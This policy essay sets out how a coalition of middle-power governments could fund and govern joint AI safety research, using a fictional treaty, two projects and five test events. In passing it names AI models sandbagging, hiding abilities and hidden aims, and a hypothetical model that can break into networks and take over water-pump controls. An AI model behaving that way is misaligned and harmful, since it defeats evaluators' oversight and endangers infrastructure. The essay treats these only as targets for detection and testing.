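If only three states paid, they would lose money, so they would not go ahead. If four paid, each would gain £0.5 million. Any state that then left would lose that gain because the project would collapse, so each has a reason to stay. But if five paid, any one of them could leave and expect the other four to continue. Self-interest alone would therefore produce a group of four, with the other six states getting the results without paying.

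This is one reason an agreement should take effect only once enough states have committed money. If the minimum is ten, no state can assume that the others will pay instead. But a single refusal would then stop the project, so a minimum of six or seven might be safer.

Real research can usually be scaled down if a state leaves. A £10 million grant programme that loses a member can become an £8 million programme, so the state that leaves still gets most of the benefit, which makes free-riding more tempting. Single projects with a fixed cost, such as building a test network like Zero Energy, give members more reason to stay than a general fund does.

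Members can also reserve some benefits for states that pay, such as votes on research topics, places for visiting staff and time on shared computers. In the example, a fifth state would pay £2 million to join, so these benefits must be worth more than that to persuade it. A tenth state would pay only £1 million. Each new member is therefore easier to persuade than the one before, as long as the benefits do not shrink as the group grows.

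Warnings and safety methods are poor benefits to reserve for paying members. If members hid a serious flaw from a country that had not paid, attackers could use its unprotected computers against everyone else. Members lose almost nothing by letting outsiders read a finding, and they benefit when a non-member makes its systems safer. They should worry more about partners that stop paying than about who reads the results.

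By the same reasoning, a middle-power coalition should not mind much if the United States uses its research for free, since the coalition wants American developers to adopt its methods. It should still try to get something in return, such as access to models or computing credits, because taxpayers in Canada or Japan may not want to subsidise some of the world's richest companies indefinitely.

### Members with unequal means

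If every member had to pay the same amount, poorer states would either stay out or have little money left for their own research. Contributions based on national income avoid this. Suppose Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan, Kenya and Singapore split the cost of a £50 million programme in proportion to their 2025 GDP. Kenya would pay a little under 1%, or roughly £400,000.

Poorer members can contribute local knowledge as well as money. In earlier joint tests, safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English, and models sometimes gave part of a harmful answer in Kiswahili. Researchers in Nairobi are much better placed than those in London to write realistic tests of fraud or medical advice for Kenyan users. The results also help richer members, whose people use the same models.

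Involving more countries also matters politically. A UN institution like the one proposed in the Call would need support from many developing countries, which are unlikely to trust safety standards written entirely by rich states. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said when he signed that because the risks cross borders, governments need to keep finding practical ways to involve more countries (The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*).

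Adding members slows decisions, and a country with few specialists may have to take people away from its own hospitals or cyber defence to attend meetings. Some governments could also use AI research to improve surveillance. A state's wealth should not determine whether it can join open research or receive classified findings. The members should apply the same security requirements to everyone and help poorer states meet them.

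CERN offers associate membership to countries such as India and Pakistan, which pay a reduced contribution and have more limited rights. A similar arrangement could suit states that want to join a few AI projects, but it could also leave them in a permanently junior role. Kenya has had something like that role in the network's joint tests. It would learn more, and could catch more of its partners' mistakes, if it had the computing time and staff to repeat a test itself.

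Such tests need not be expensive. With £300,000 a year in computing time and two paid placements at a larger institute, Kenya could rerun selected tests on open-weight models and train people to do more later. The programme would have to pay the researchers' salaries when they returned home, or other employers might soon hire them away.

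## A worked example of an agreement and two projects

Suppose Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Kenya and Singapore sign a short framework agreement on AI safety research. All six join Project A, which does alignment research on open-weight models and publishes the results. Australia, Britain and Canada, which already have secure channels through the Five Eyes, also join Project B. It tests an American company's unreleased model and keeps some findings secret.

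No government has proposed the agreement in this example, and its figures and the events that test it are fictional. But several of its clauses come from real agreements on defence research.

### The framework agreement

The six governments sign a treaty with one article for each row of the table. It takes effect once three of them have ratified it.

| Clause | What it says |
|---|---|
| Parties | The six states; others may join if all the members agree |
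| Implementing agents | Each state names its national AI institute or a ministry; a replacement receives nothing until the others have had 90 days to object |
| Starting a project | Any two or more states may start one after telling the rest |
| Money | The treaty commits none; each project has its own budget |
| Access | No state promises a model that it does not own |
| Background information | It still belongs to its owner, and partners may use it only for the project |
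| Ownership of results | Whoever produces a result owns it; every government in the project gets a free, permanent licence |
| Publication | Partners see a paper 20 working days in advance and can delay it only for listed dangers |
| Warnings | All six states receive an unclassified warning of any serious danger within five working days |
| Security | Existing security agreements cover classified information |
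| Suspension | A state may stop sharing at once, but must explain why within five days; a committee of all six reviews the decision |
| Exit | 90 days' notice to leave a project, 180 to leave the treaty |
| Conflicts between texts | The treaty prevails unless a project openly departs from it; no project may drop the warnings |

The rule on starting projects comes from the *Memorandum of Understanding for the International Cooperative Engagement Program for Polar Research* (2020), which covers military research by Canada, Denmark, Finland, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and the United States. Two or more of these states can start a project without the others' approval, as long as they notify the others and send them a summary before signing. A state that does not sign counts as a third party and has no right to the project's information.

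Under this rule, Kenya cannot block Project B. The rule alone would also leave Kenya's government unaware of any danger that Project B discovered, so the treaty adds the clause on warnings.

The notice periods come from a 2009 memorandum between the American and British defence ministries on soldiers' equipment, published in the U.S. Department of State's *Treaties and Other International Acts Series 09-312* (2009). That memorandum also lets a project's text override the general terms. This is useful, but without a limit, three states could agree among themselves to stop warning the other three.

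Governments regularly add projects under standing terms like these. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, has 12 memoranda with single countries and two with groups. One group includes Australia, Britain and Canada, DOT&E reported in 2023. In the 2024 fiscal year, the office signed 16 new project agreements and had 17 older ones still running, according to DOT&E's *International Test and Evaluation Program (ITEP)*. These figures do not show how long each agreement took to negotiate.

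### The two project arrangements

Project A looks for ways to detect sandbagging and hidden aims in AI models. Britain pays £4 million, Japan £3 million, Canada £2 million, Australia £1.5 million, Singapore £1.2 million and Kenya £300,000. Project B tests whether the unreleased model can break into computer networks and whether it hides its abilities.

| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | All six states | Australia, Britain, Canada |
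| Who signs | The six implementing agents | The three national institutes |
| Length | 24 months | 12 months |
| Money | A £12 million common fund, awarded on merit, with £1.2 million reserved for new teams | Each state pays its own staff and puts £500,000 into a shared budget |
| Access | Anyone can download the models | Remote use with safeguards off, and fine-tuning |
| Background information | Mostly public software and test questions | Secret answer keys, unpublished tests, the developer's notes on training |
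| Ownership | Research teams own their results; six governments have a licence | Institutes own their reports; the developer owns the model and its design secrets |
| Publication | Normal, after the partners' review | A summary once the model is on sale |
| Security | Ordinary computers, with limits on dangerous results | Up to Secret, in approved buildings |
| Decisions | Four votes of six | Two votes of three on the test plan; all three to release a joint secret |
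| Joining later | Any treaty member that pays a share | Needs the consent of all three states and the developer |
| Leaving | 90 days' notice | 90 days' notice, but access to the model ends the same day |

NIST has made a similar division inside the United States. It runs an AI research consortium that companies, universities and nonprofits can apply to join. If the consortium takes on national-security research, separate groups will do it under stricter rules, and NIST alone will choose who takes part (PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider*).

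Project B also needs a *classification guide*, a document that sets the level of secrecy for each kind of information. Under the 2009 memorandum, officials have three months after signing to write the guide, and no one may share classified information until the security authorities have approved it. Three months is a quarter of Project B's length, so the three institutes finish their guide before they sign.

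### What the developer signs

The developer signs a separate contract, the *access agreement*, with the three institutes together. It has no part in the treaty, which is between states, or in Project A, which does not need its model. It could sign the Project B arrangement, as companies can under the Generation IV treaty, but it would then help decide what the project reports about its own product. Signing with all three institutes would be a change from August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic each signed with the American institute alone (SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*).

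The developer promises to:

- provide its newest unreleased model, with safeguards off, at least 20 working days before release;
- tell the testers what it left out of the training data;
- allow fine-tuning within a week if the model seems to be hiding an ability;
- let the institutes warn all six governments of a serious danger, after it has had two working days to correct errors;
- apply for any American export licence before the tests begin;
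- give ten working days' notice before ending access, except in a security emergency or under a government order.

In return, the institutes promise not to copy the weights or reveal the developer's secrets. They accept binding arbitration and will pay up to £20 million if they cause a leak. A developer whose model is worth billions may want a higher limit, and Canada's finance ministry may object to one this high.

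The developer will probably also want to limit how governments use the results. NIST's *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference*, a contract for companies that submit models to one of its testing programmes, states that the tests will not serve oversight, reporting or certification. Such a limit is reasonable for exploratory research, but it would defeat the purpose of Project B, whose members want to act on what they find. The three institutes could offer narrower terms, under which they will not certify the model as safe and the developer may not advertise the tests as approval.

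### Five events

#### The developer withdraws access

Ten days into a 20-day test, the developer closes the testers' accounts. If it changed its mind, it has broken its promise of notice, and an arbitrator can make it pay the wasted costs. If the American government ordered it to stop, as in June 2026, the developer owes nothing. The Project B committee then decides whether to spend the remaining money on another model.

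A stricter clause would be hard to get, because even close allies keep the right to take back what they lend. Under the 2009 memorandum, a ministry that lends equipment for testing outside a project can end the loan immediately, but the borrower must give 60 days' notice.

The institutes keep their logs and may tell all six governments that the tests were incomplete, which might embarrass the developer into reconsidering. But no clause can force the developer to reopen the accounts, and ten days of testing may be too little to support any conclusion. Project A is unaffected because it uses models that anyone can download.

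#### A result of Project A is dangerous to publish

A Canadian university team in Project A finds that cheap fine-tuning can teach open-weight models about dangerous viruses, even though their developers left that material out of the training data. The team sends its draft paper to the partners, and Singapore objects.

The publication clause allows a delay only if a paper would make it much easier to harm many people or attack essential services. Unlike the Generation IV treaty, it has no exception for commercial secrets. A state could use such an exception to protect its own AI companies. The Project A committee asks three scientists for advice, one from outside the project, and votes within 30 days. It can remove the recipe from the paper with four votes, but it cannot suppress the finding that the safeguard fails.

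The committee still has to decide how to protect the recipe. It cannot classify it, because some of the six states have no security agreements with each other. Both defence memoranda have a middle category, *controlled unclassified information*, which is not secret but is restricted to people who need it for the work. Under the 2009 memorandum, each government must use every lawful means to protect such information, including from freedom-of-information requests, and must tell the other at once if it may have to release any. These rules bind the university only if its grant agreement contains them.

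The review may also come too late, because by then the team has worked on ordinary laptops for months and may have described the method to colleagues. Requiring teams to report a worrying result when they first see it would be safer, although they may not recognise the danger. Researchers outside the project could also discover the same method.

#### Britain classifies a finding that the others need

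In Project B, British testers find that the model can take over the pumps in a common type of water-treatment plant. Britain classifies their report as Secret. Australia and Canada can read it under the project's security rules, but Japan, Kenya and Singapore, which use the same pumps, cannot.

Under the warning clause, Britain has five working days to tell all six governments which equipment is at risk, how certain the testers are and what operators should do. An Australian or Canadian official who has read the report checks that the warning matches it. If Japan finds the warning too vague, it can raise the matter in the treaty's committee, but Britain decides what stays secret, because few governments would sign a treaty that let others declassify their information. Originator control would also let the United States decide what stays secret in any American intelligence in the report.

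Japan's water companies may therefore have to shut down pumps without seeing the evidence. Britain could let a Japanese engineer with a security clearance read the full report in London, since the two countries have a security agreement. It could not do this for a state without such an agreement. That state would have to trust the warning, because it could not access the model to repeat the test.

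#### Australia leaves with its staff and data

At the end of the eighth month, Australia gives notice that it is leaving both projects. The exit clause requires it to keep paying its share for another three months. The 2009 memorandum has the same rule, and also requires a state that leaves to pay the cost of changing or cancelling joint contracts, up to a limit set in advance.

If Australia pays its £1.5 million for Project A in equal monthly instalments, it will have paid £687,500 when it leaves. The unpaid £812,500 is about 7% of the budget. The other five partners decide whether to replace the money or reduce the work. The polar memorandum requires partners to discuss this immediately when one cuts its funding, but does not oblige them to replace the money.

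Both sides keep the information they have received from each other, under the same restrictions as before. Australia can continue to use Project A's results, and the others can continue to use Australian software for the project. The rules are stricter for Project B. Australia's access to the model ends on the day it gives notice, and it must delete the developer's confidential material and confirm this in writing. The developer cannot reliably check whether any copies remain.

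Specialists are harder to replace than funding. Australia employs the specialists it has lent to the British institute and can recall them once its notice period ends. If one of them wrote the software that runs Project B's tests, the project could stall when that person leaves. To reduce that risk, the arrangement requires written instructions for every important tool and a second person, from another state, who can run it. Specialists who leave will still remember what they learned, and some may later work for the developer's competitors.

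#### A new model makes the tests obsolete

After four months, the developer's next model breaks into Project B's test network on every attempt, so the test can no longer show whether one model is more capable than another. A harder network would cost £450,000.

Each state has a project officer who manages its part of the work. Together the three officers can change the test plan and move up to £300,000 between tasks. The new network costs more than that, so the committee has to approve it by two votes of three. To increase the £1.5 million budget, all three governments would have to amend the arrangement in writing. Under the polar memorandum, project officers also update the plan, and proposed amendments go to a committee.

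This division matters because amendments can be slow. When NIST changed the direction of its consortium in May 2026, it told members they might have to sign amendments to their agreements. Amending an agreement is sensible when its purpose changes, but would be a poor way to replace a test.

The access agreement covers the developer's newest unreleased model, so the institutes do not need to negotiate again. If a different company had built the new model, the institutes would have no right to test it. Time is a larger problem. If Project B's new network took five months to build, as Zero Energy did, it would be ready in the ninth month of a 12-month project, and another model might by then be able to defeat it.

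### The same events under a memorandum or a laboratory

The six states could instead have signed a two-page memorandum saying that their institutes intend to cooperate, with each institute making its own arrangements with developers. Or they could have founded a laboratory with its own staff, computers and secure building.

| Event | Plain memorandum | Treaty with projects | Standing laboratory |
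|---|---|---|---|
| Developer withdraws access | Some institutes may keep theirs | All three lose access, but may recover costs | The laboratory loses access; its staff can turn to open-weight models |
| Result is dangerous to publish | Institutes can only ask each other to wait | Partners can delay the paper and remove details | The director can stop publication the same day |
| One state classifies a finding | It shares what it likes | All six get a warning; two partners get the report | Members share the laboratory's own findings, but not secrets that one state supplied |
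| State leaves | It can go immediately and owes nothing | It gives 90 days' notice and keeps paying | It may owe money for years; most staff can stay |
| Tests become obsolete | Staff agree on new ones by email | Officers or a committee change the plan | The director changes the plan, within a fixed budget |

The treaty works better than the memorandum when the partners' interests conflict. Under the memorandum, Japan would have no right to a warning about its water plants, and Australia could suddenly leave Project A short of money. The memorandum works better for the obsolete tests, because nobody has to call a vote. It also spreads the risk of losing access. If the developer quarrels with Britain, Canada may still have its own agreement, whereas the joint access agreement could end for all three.

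A memorandum can be more detailed than this. The two defence memoranda contain most of the treaty's clauses, and the polar one runs to more than 100 pages with its annexes. The six governments could sign a detailed but non-binding text sooner than they could ratify a treaty. But then Australia would not be legally required to pay during its notice period, nor Britain to send the warning.

The laboratory would handle the dangerous paper and Australia's departure better than the treaty would, because it employs the researchers and owns their equipment. But it would take longer to start, if CERN's four years of negotiation are a guide, and cost more to run. Sixty staff at £150,000 each would cost £9 million a year, excluding computers, compared with £6 million a year for all of Project A. The laboratory would also need separate rooms, networks and staff inside the same building to keep Project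 B's secrets from three of its six members.
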